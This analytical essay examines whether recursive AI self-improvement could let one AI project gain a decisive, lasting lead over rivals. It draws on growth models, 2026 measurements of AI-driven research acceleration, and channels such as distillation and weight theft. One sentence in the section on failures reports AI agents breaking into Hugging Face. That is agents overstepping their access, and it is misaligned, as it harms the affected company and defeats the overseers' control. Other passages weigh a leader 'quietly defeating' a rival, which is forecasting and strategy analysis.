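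A ceiling has a larger effect on the r = 2 case. If growth stops abruptly at the level the leader reaches a week (0.25 months) before its asymptote, the leader is 17 times as capable as the follower at that moment. The ratio falls to 13 after one month, 9 after two months and 5 after three, and the follower reaches the ceiling after four. Counting the time before the leader stopped, the ratio is above 5 for less than four months. If a plan for quietly defeating the follower needs a fivefold advantage, it has to succeed within that period, including any time for building equipment or waiting for physical experiments.

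Forethought expects lagging countries to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology, unless the leader has used its temporary lead to take resources that others can't then obtain. Its example is the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. On this view, self-improvement alone would not make the lead permanent, and the leader would also have to claim something scarce while it was well ahead.

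The two projects also may not face the same ceiling. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit, all self-improving systems will eventually reach it and may even settle on the same design. He thinks such systems might cooperate because they would recognise each other as the same agent, so the two might not remain rivals once the second caught up. But he allows that there may be several best designs, or none. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence, in which case the project whose method has the higher ceiling could win even if it started later.

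### Improvement in rounds

The growth equation assumes that an AI improves continuously and uses each gain immediately. Real projects improve in steps, because a model helps to design its successor, which contributes nothing until its training is finished. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions.

This removes the asymptote in most cases. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, and if every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Capability on that date is therefore finite, however fast the gains increase. With r = 2, capability in fixed rounds grows doubly exponentially (the exponent itself grows exponentially) but is still finite on every date.

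For an asymptote, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the lengths of all the rounds to have a finite sum. Rounds lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, all fit into one year, but the sum of rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, has no limit. The gains can even get smaller from round to round, provided that their total has no upper bound.

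Ord illustrates the successful case with a model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, proposed in 1985. AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they do the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, with an asymptote after four years. The leader's advantage over a follower four months behind would grow almost as it did in the r = 2 example. The leader's computers are 4 times as fast as the follower's one month before the leader's asymptote and 16 times as fast a week before it, compared with 5 and 17 times in the smooth equation.

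Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Better training methods take months to produce a new model, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* orders the loops similarly. Software has the shortest delays and will probably be automated first, while chip production has the longest because companies have to build factories.

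Rounds also make a four-month lead intermittent. If each round takes six months, the leader finishes rounds at months 0, 6 and 12, and the follower finishes the same rounds at months 4, 10 and 16. The leader is one round ahead from month 0 to month 4, and the two are level from month 4 until the leader finishes its next round at month 6. This pattern repeats, so the follower is level with the leader for two months in every six.

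The leader's advantage can still become very large between these periods. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level, which is a stepwise version of the r = 2 equation. Capability then rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A leader one round ahead is first 2 times as capable as the follower, then 3, 7 and 43 times. Even the 43-fold advantage disappears after four months. A comparison at month 5 would show no gap and one at month 7 would show a big one, so a single measurement of two such projects could be badly misleading in either direction.

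These level periods exist only because the lead is shorter than the round. With one-month rounds, a project four months ahead is always four rounds ahead, and if each round doubles capability, it is 16 times as capable as its rival. With two-week rounds, it would be 256 or 512 times as capable, depending on when the two are compared. Real projects also run several loops of different lengths at once, which would make the steps less distinct. Comparing the lead with the generation time is still useful, and Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

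He also sketches how an explosion might go if the generation time falls to a minimum. Growth is exponential while people do the research, accelerates as AI takes over, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off. With a four-month lead, if the doubling time falls from four months to one, the capability ratio starts at 2, rises to 16, stays there for a while and then falls to 1. This seems more believable than a ratio that grows forever, and it makes the minimum generation time and the height of the ceiling more important than whether an asymptote exists.

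### For and against a single winner

Ord says in his introduction that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. His paper does not model two competitors, but the calculations above support his claim. In one of his examples, monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising, which gives capability proportional to e^(0.05t²). With a four-month lead, the leader is about 55 times as capable as its rival at month 12 and about 800,000 times as capable at month 36. No real project could keep that up for three years, but the example shows that the gap can widen even without an asymptote.

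Faster research alone is enough to widen the lead for a time. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. When both projects have this speed-up, a follower four months behind is 40 months of ordinary progress behind. If ordinary progress doubles capability every four months, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's goes from 2 to 1,024. Even in the r = 1/2 example, if the leader gets a tenfold speed-up at month 36 and the follower gets it four months later, the ratio rises from 1.27 to about 4.5 over those four months before falling again.

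The contrary argument is that self-improvement has diminishing returns. Yampolskiy reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that, in a series of programs where each writes the next, the algorithmic complexity of the nth program (the length of its shortest description) grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because "Run the first program and let it rewrite itself n times" fully describes the nth program, and only the number n gets longer, by one digit whenever n grows tenfold. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge in practice. He adds that Yudkowsky had also considered logarithmic returns.

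Yampolskiy does not work out what this would mean for two rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger infer from his paper that the gap would shrink, and a simple calculation supports this. If capability grew as the logarithm of time, a four-month lead would give a ratio of 1.19 at month 12 and 1.03 at month 36. The difference would also shrink, by about 70%, whereas it grew in the r = 1/2 example. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs and is run on its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon stop improving. A rival one step behind would trail by 20%, then by 3%, and would catch up once the leader stopped improving.

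Mahoney's result is weak evidence for this pattern in AI research because it covers a program that rewrites itself without receiving new information, while an AI project runs experiments and collects data. A short program can also be very capable, and Yampolskiy expects the most capable systems to look for the smallest program that achieves maximum ability. He presents diminishing returns as one of several possible obstacles and leaves open whether an advanced system would improve faster because it is more able or more slowly because the easy gains are gone.

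The proof also measures time in rounds, while a race takes place in months. Ord's theorem permits an asymptote even with logarithmic returns if the rounds get short fast enough, but that may not help the leader much. Suppose Solomonoff's AI researchers make gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in successive rounds, which add up roughly to a logarithm, and the rounds shrink as in his example. One minute before the leader's asymptote, the leader has finished 21 rounds and the follower three, yet the leader is only about twice as capable. If returns are logarithmic, which is an empirical question about r, Turchin and Denkenberger's conclusion is close to right in practice even where it fails mathematically.

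### Projects with different compute or methods

All these results assume that the projects differ only in when they started. If the follower's k is higher, it moves along the same curve faster than the leader, by a factor of g. Every month it covers g months of the curve while the leader covers one, so it gains g − 1 months and makes up a four-month lead in 4/(g − 1) months, whatever the growth exponent. A follower that is 25% faster catches up in 16 months, one 50% faster in 8, and one twice as fast in 4.

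With r above 1, the follower may run out of time. If the leader has s months left before its asymptote, the follower has to make up its four-month lag in that time, so g must be more than 1 + 4/s. A year before the asymptote, the follower needs to be only a little over a third faster. A month before, it would have to be more than five times as fast, and a week before, more than 17 times. Kamimura and Kaneko state the same condition for molecules: with an exponent of 2, the one with the larger product of starting level and k reaches infinity first. Being first therefore protects the leader late in an explosion, but only a little at the start.

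Computing power is one reason for k to differ. In the economic models that Ord discusses, the amount of AI research labour is compute (C) times the efficiency of the software (A). Putting this into a standard equation for the growth of ideas gives

Rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. So k contains C^λ, and r is 1 + λ − β. If λ is 1, a follower with twice the leader's compute is twice as fast and catches up in four months. If λ is 1/2, it is 1.41 times as fast and needs almost ten months. If λ is 1/4, it needs about 21 months.

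*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why λ may be well below 1. A second team making the same discovery adds almost nothing, unlike a second factory making the same product, which doubles output. A low λ makes extra compute less useful to a follower, but it also weakens self-improvement, because it applies equally to the extra labour from better software. Anyone who dismisses a follower's larger stock of chips for this reason should also lower their estimate of r.

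Compute could matter more if it becomes the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30 times, because their experiments would still need chips. This limits the speed of progress but not the level AI can eventually reach. If two projects ran at the maximum speed, a four-month lead would equal ten years of progress at today's pace. But in this type of formula the maximum speed is proportional to compute, so a follower with twice as many chips could go twice as fast and again close the four-month gap in four months.

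A better method can change r. Suppose the leader's method gives r = 1 with a doubling every four months, and the follower, at half the leader's level, finds a method with r = 2 that at first gives the same percentage growth. The follower overtakes after about four and a half months. Because their growth rates start out equal, the leader might not notice the danger until quite late. A project's lead over a rival with a similar method is therefore weak evidence of its lead over a project that is trying something different.

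The opposite case, in which the leader is also faster, may be more common. American companies lead China's in models, and the United States has far more AI chips. When the leader is faster, its lead in months grows. If the follower is four months behind and only 80% as fast, it needs 20 months to reach the level that the leader will reach in 12. The lead therefore doubles to eight months in a year, and the capability ratio is larger than in any of the equal-speed calculations.

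## Checking how fast AI research is speeding up

Self-improvement widens a capability gap without limit only if the growth exponent is above 1, although a single speed-up can widen it for a time. To find out which case applies today, economists estimate how much progress research effort produces, and laboratories and outside evaluators measure how much AI speeds up the work. The economists' estimates are too imprecise to place the exponent above or below 1. The measurements now point to a real speed-up, at least at one company, but don't yet show that it leads to further speed-ups.

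### Returns to research

The standard equation for the growth of ideas includes two effects that hold research back. The parameter λ accounts for duplicated work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect, and a λ of 1 means no duplication. The parameter β accounts for the growing scarcity of ideas, called the fishing-out effect, and a higher β means ideas run out faster.

If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The extra researchers multiply the percentage growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ, but new ideas also become scarcer, which divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15%, and with the values swapped, each doubling lowers it by 13%.

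Ord's exponent r is 1 + λ − β, while Tom Davidson of Forethought and his co-authors use r for λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ = β, so the threshold is the same, but the values generally differ otherwise. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Davidson's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.5. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, Davidson's r is still 2 but Ord's is only 1.1. The asymptote arrives after 3.4 times the current doubling time in the first case and about 15 times in the second. Using a published λ/β as Ord's exponent can therefore make an explosion look far more sudden than the estimate implies.

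It is easier to estimate λ/β from historical data than to estimate λ or β alone. If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. It assumes that efficiency triples every year, meaning that reaching a given capability takes a third as much computing as a year earlier. It also assumes that research effort triples every year, based on the growth in staff and chips. The ratio is then ln 3/ln 3, or 1, which is exactly on the threshold.

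Their list of other estimates shows how little that result settles. The right-hand column below keeps their assumption that effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 |
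| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.10 |

If effort only doubles each year, the low end of the staff estimates, every ratio rises by more than half. So the published figures are consistent with anything from growth that fades to a rapid explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies finding that ideas get harder to find in software and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. These findings show only that β is above zero, though people sometimes take them as proof that no explosion can happen. Whether automated research could cause an explosion depends on whether β is above λ.

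### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI does only part of the research today, so comparing λ with β isn't enough. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if staff numbers and computing power stopped growing. What they call "self-sustaining acceleration" requires the product of three quantities to be above 1.

1. The return to research, λ/β, which they set at 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
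3. The number of index points gained from better algorithms. They put this at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, or 4.5 points per doubling. The figure comes from the effect of extra computing power, and they assume that better algorithms work the same way.

The second quantity must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

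For comparison, they use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. The true gain is probably lower, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and engineering is only part of research. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

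That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% gain would pass. If the staff's true gain was twofold, the result is 4% per point and the loop falls short of the threshold on either estimate. OpenAI has reported that coding agents' share of its research computing grew 100-fold in six months. That suggests research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return.

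In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for interpreting future data than for judging how fast AI research is speeding up now.

It also leaves out money. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips and data, which improve its next models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could matter more for a lead, because rivals can't buy the chips that the leader has already bought.

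### The dispute over chips for experiments

AI researchers mostly test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its products. If AI could suggest a thousand times as many ideas but there were no extra chips to test them, progress might speed up very little.

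How much AI research speeds up depends mainly on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a discovery takes ten experiments however clever the researchers are. A laboratory with enough chips to run 100 experiments a month then makes ten discoveries a month, whether it has 50 AI researchers or 50,000. But if better researchers choose their experiments so well that five are enough, the laboratory makes twenty discoveries a month with the same chips. It is hard to tell from past data which case is closer to the truth, because staff and chips have grown together.

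Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier tried to answer this by studying how laboratories' use of staff and computing changed with their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. The paper proposes giving teams random amounts of staff and computing or, more cheaply, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. If doubling both would help a lot but doubling only the researchers would barely help, computing is the bottleneck.

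Another argument comes from evidence that better algorithms have helped the largest models most. In the extreme case, an improvement brings no benefit until a project has enough computing power to use it, so automated researchers would find many improvements they couldn't use until they had more chips. But developers may have found improvements that suit large models because they expected to build large models. If they stopped getting more chips, they might look for improvements that don't depend on larger models.

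### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades the company's research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a person. At AL4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI does large chunks under close direction) or higher, and none was at AL5. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and had its own models rate the tasks.

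The increase is striking, but the share of tasks AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose those tasks used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. The researchers would then do the same work in 74% of the time, which makes them 1.35 times as fast. To make them ten times as fast, AI would have to take over tasks that used to fill 90% of their time. The real effect could be larger than 1.35, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an October study by Anthropic that found agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

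In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. This is good evidence that researchers find the tools useful, but it doesn't measure how much research they produce.

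Anthropic also estimated its overall speedup in its August 2026 risk report. It said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible.

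### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

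METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate also varies with the method used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. This lower figure might mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

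METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Eighty percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would give a speed-up of roughly 1.7 times. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, because the headline figure of two covers all causes.

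The limitations are serious. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and has little confidence in that finding.

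### Is the loop closing?

One reading is that AI research is speeding up quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This view depends heavily on the unreleased models, and thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

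Supporters can also point to progress in choosing what to do next, a part of research where people still have an advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude was given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. The step proposed by Anthropic's best model was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments at which people had done badly, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but the improvement between models is informative.

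Sceptics think other causes explain much of the recent progress. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was probably not helping researchers enough to account for Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes much of that model's improvement to a larger or better initial training run, in which case progress might slow again. Ramez Naam, a prominent sceptic, thinks results on OpenAI's real research tasks are flat.

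METR's later findings weaken the case that computing explains the acceleration, but they support the sceptics on timing, because METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic now looks fairly strong, but it is still weak on whether each gain is producing a larger one. A single year of faster progress could equally reflect a lasting speed-up of constant size. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

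### Common mistakes

People often mistake lines of code for research progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this increase implies researchers' output more than doubled, but only if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

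People's estimates of their own productivity have a similar problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast. A person who finishes one task 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments, computing time or a colleague's decision. In a broader survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains, gave the lowest estimates.

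Observers can also easily mistake a one-off gain for a compounding one. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. It may strip those branches very quickly and then have little left to do. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, compared with the 4 times that a skilled person achieves in four to eight hours. But if running that code takes half of a project's time, making it 52 times faster makes the whole project less than twice as fast, and the other half limits any further gain.

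Past improvements also leave fewer to find. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people and AI made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33-fold. The Decoder reports that AI agents had contributed only a little of this. METR then gave six AI models the already heavily optimised code to improve further. This is a better test of whether AI can find the harder improvements than starting from slow code.

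It takes more than one year of data to tell whether a company has made a one-off improvement, sped up permanently, or begun to make compounding gains. Suppose a company that normally gains 10 index points a year gains 20. After a one-off improvement, it might gain 10 the next year. After a lasting speed-up, it would gain 20 every year. If the gains compound, it might gain 30 the next year and 45 the year after, without faster growth in staff or chips.

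Finally, growth across the industry can look like one project's self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If every company's chips and staff grow faster than before, every company may improve faster even if AI contributes nothing to the research. The leader's progress would then be weak evidence of self-improvement, and its followers would be speeding up too. METR checked this for training computing at Anthropic, but its study covers only one company, so it can't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from the others.

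### When a few months would be a large lead

A six-month lead at today's pace can be converted into months of progress at the pace before October 2025. If both projects go through the same acceleration six months apart, the converted lead is six months times the speed-up. METR's figure of 1.9 gives about 11 months, and its lower figure of 1.4 gives about eight. At six times the old pace, the lead would be equivalent to three years of progress, about the time from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which would be a large lead. A four-month lead would be equivalent to three years if the pace were nine times the old one.

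The faster pace would also have to last. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and jumps to six times the old pace while its follower stays at the old one. Its lead, measured in months of progress at the old pace, would grow by five each month, reaching 36 after six months. A burst lasting one month would bring it only to 11. The measurement should include unreleased models from both companies and work that is hard to check automatically, because a leader could be years ahead in programming and barely ahead at anything else it would need to defeat a rival.

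The gain in research effort per index point is the figure to watch for whether the acceleration could continue without more staff and chips. If the estimate of the return to research is right, several models in a row above 15% would suggest that the loop had become self-sustaining. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity gain with its newest internal model as with Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that would exceed 15% per point if the newer model scores less than five points higher on the index, but METR regards such polls as very weak evidence. A controlled trial that gave similar research teams successive models would be much more convincing.

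Evaluators would also need to know the follower's pace. If the leader is moving at six times the old pace and the follower at only three times, the gap grows each month by what used to be three months of progress.

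## Allowing for leaks, imitation and pauses

In the calculations so far, the follower does its own research. Real followers also copy the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff, train on its products' answers and may steal its models. A leader can also choose to pause. How much a leak shortens the lead depends on what leaks. A leaked idea shortens the follower's research. A finished model immediately brings the follower up to that model's level, but may not help it go further. The ability to make the next model is the most valuable to the follower, because it is still useful after the leader has moved on.

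### The Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. The first Soviet bomb, in August 1949, closely followed the American design. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the American lead would have been five or six years instead of four.

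Even with the design, the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its first bomb. Fuchs could not send uranium, and the reactor that made the plutonium did not start until June 1948, three years after his report. The Soviet physicists soon stopped depending on him, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

AI depends on chips and electricity the way nuclear weapons depend on uranium. But a stolen model is more useful than a stolen bomb design, because it works as soon as the thief has the computers to run it.

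### Papers, people and failures

Laboratories learn ideas from what their rivals publish, and sometimes learn only that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put effort into a method once a rival has shown that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), and several laboratories followed with their own. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the preview of o1.

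These figures are the time it took to copy, which is easily mistaken for the time saved. If a follower copies a method in seven months but would have needed eighteen to find it alone, publication has saved it eleven months. Nobody can observe how long the follower would have taken alone, so any estimate of the saving is partly a guess.

Companies that publish weights pass on a finished model too. Willison (2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, as saying that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models. Some had started work on such models only after DeepSeek's success. Newcomers can evidently get close to the open frontier fast, although that frontier is some months behind the closed one.

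Staff who change employer take with them unpublished ideas and the practical skill to use them, which together are close to the ability to make the next model. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating for this reason, but Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789 and built water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Epoch AI suggests that innovations could spread through gossip and through staff moving from laboratories with a lot of computing power to those with less. A researcher who leaves a company that is six months ahead knows its methods only up to the day they leave, so if rebuilding them takes three months, the new employer saves at most three months. That knowledge goes out of date sooner when the field moves faster.

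A follower can also save time by skipping what the leader tried without success. If a problem has twelve plausible approaches, only one of which works, and each takes half a month to test, testing them in random order takes 3.25 months on average. A follower who knows that six of them fail needs an average of 1.75 months. Companies seldom publish such failures, so this knowledge probably spreads mostly when staff change companies. Accidents are a partial exception. OpenAI published a technical report after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and rivals could use the report to tighten their own controls without having the accident first.

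### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation gives the follower some of a finished model's skills, and American companies say Chinese ones do it on a very large scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). By September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

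Three US security agencies went further in a joint advisory, which CyberScoop quotes, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how many months copying saves. Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba's copying would bring "Mythos Preview-level" hacking ability to Chinese companies sooner, but "sooner" could mean weeks or a year. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American models to study and copy, a difference of about seven months. That includes every way of learning from a released model, so it is best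 treated as an upper limit on the time saved by distillation.

Several specialists think the true figure is much lower. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that a stronger model's answers are a very good starting point for reasoning training, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described in February "very mixed". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, and that independent laboratories would suffer most. Companies could also find other models to distill from. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, observes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough that Claude or GPT is no longer needed.

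A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's new safeguards leave distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to the company's own early results. If Chinese models fall well behind over the next year, distillation probably mattered a great deal, although tighter export controls could have the same effect.

The leader has some control over distillation, because a rival can distil only the models it can access. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up when safeguards hindered it, and moved to models with weaker safeguards. But copying can start almost immediately once a model is on sale. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's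 release.

Some of this use went beyond copying answers and helped to make the next model. Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models and to advance its research on model architecture, and Zhipu used it to filter and score training data. As AI gets better at research, a company that sells access to it will increasingly be selling research labour to its rivals.

American companies also copy Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

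### Stolen weights

A rival that copies a model's weights gets all its skills, including those the leader has kept off the market. Theft can therefore shorten the lead more than any other way of learning from the leader, and can remove nearly all of it. A rival that steals a month-old model and needs another month to get it running is then two months behind, whether it was six or twelve months behind before.

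A model's weights do not include the training code, the data or the record of failed experiments. Until recently, that meant a thief could run and adapt a stolen model but might not be able to build its successor. If the model can do AI research, the thief can also use copies of it to do that research, as many as the thief's chips can run.

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to be on the public record. In a related case, a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Those secrets would help a rival build the machines that train models. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies tell him China has probably already penetrated those companies. His account is second-hand, and getting into a network is easier than stealing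 a model. But thieves and victims both have little reason to announce a theft, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Kokotajlo and Christiano on hoarding

People often credit Paul Christiano with the view that gradual progress leaves no project far ahead. In Kokotajlo's paraphrase, many projects improve continuously, and technology spreads among them through trade and theft. The leader therefore always has rivals only slightly weaker than itself, and they can unite against it. Christiano himself expected a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo's 2019 essay accepted that forecast but argued that a project that hoards its innovations could still win.

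He began by claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of thirty years earlier. New types of warship repeatedly made entire fleets obsolete, and he asked readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. One critic replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough. Another pointed out that a better battleship gave no lasting advantage, because every country with good enough shipyards switched to the new type. These are strong objections to the analogy, and they suggest that a superior design is worth little without the industry to support it.

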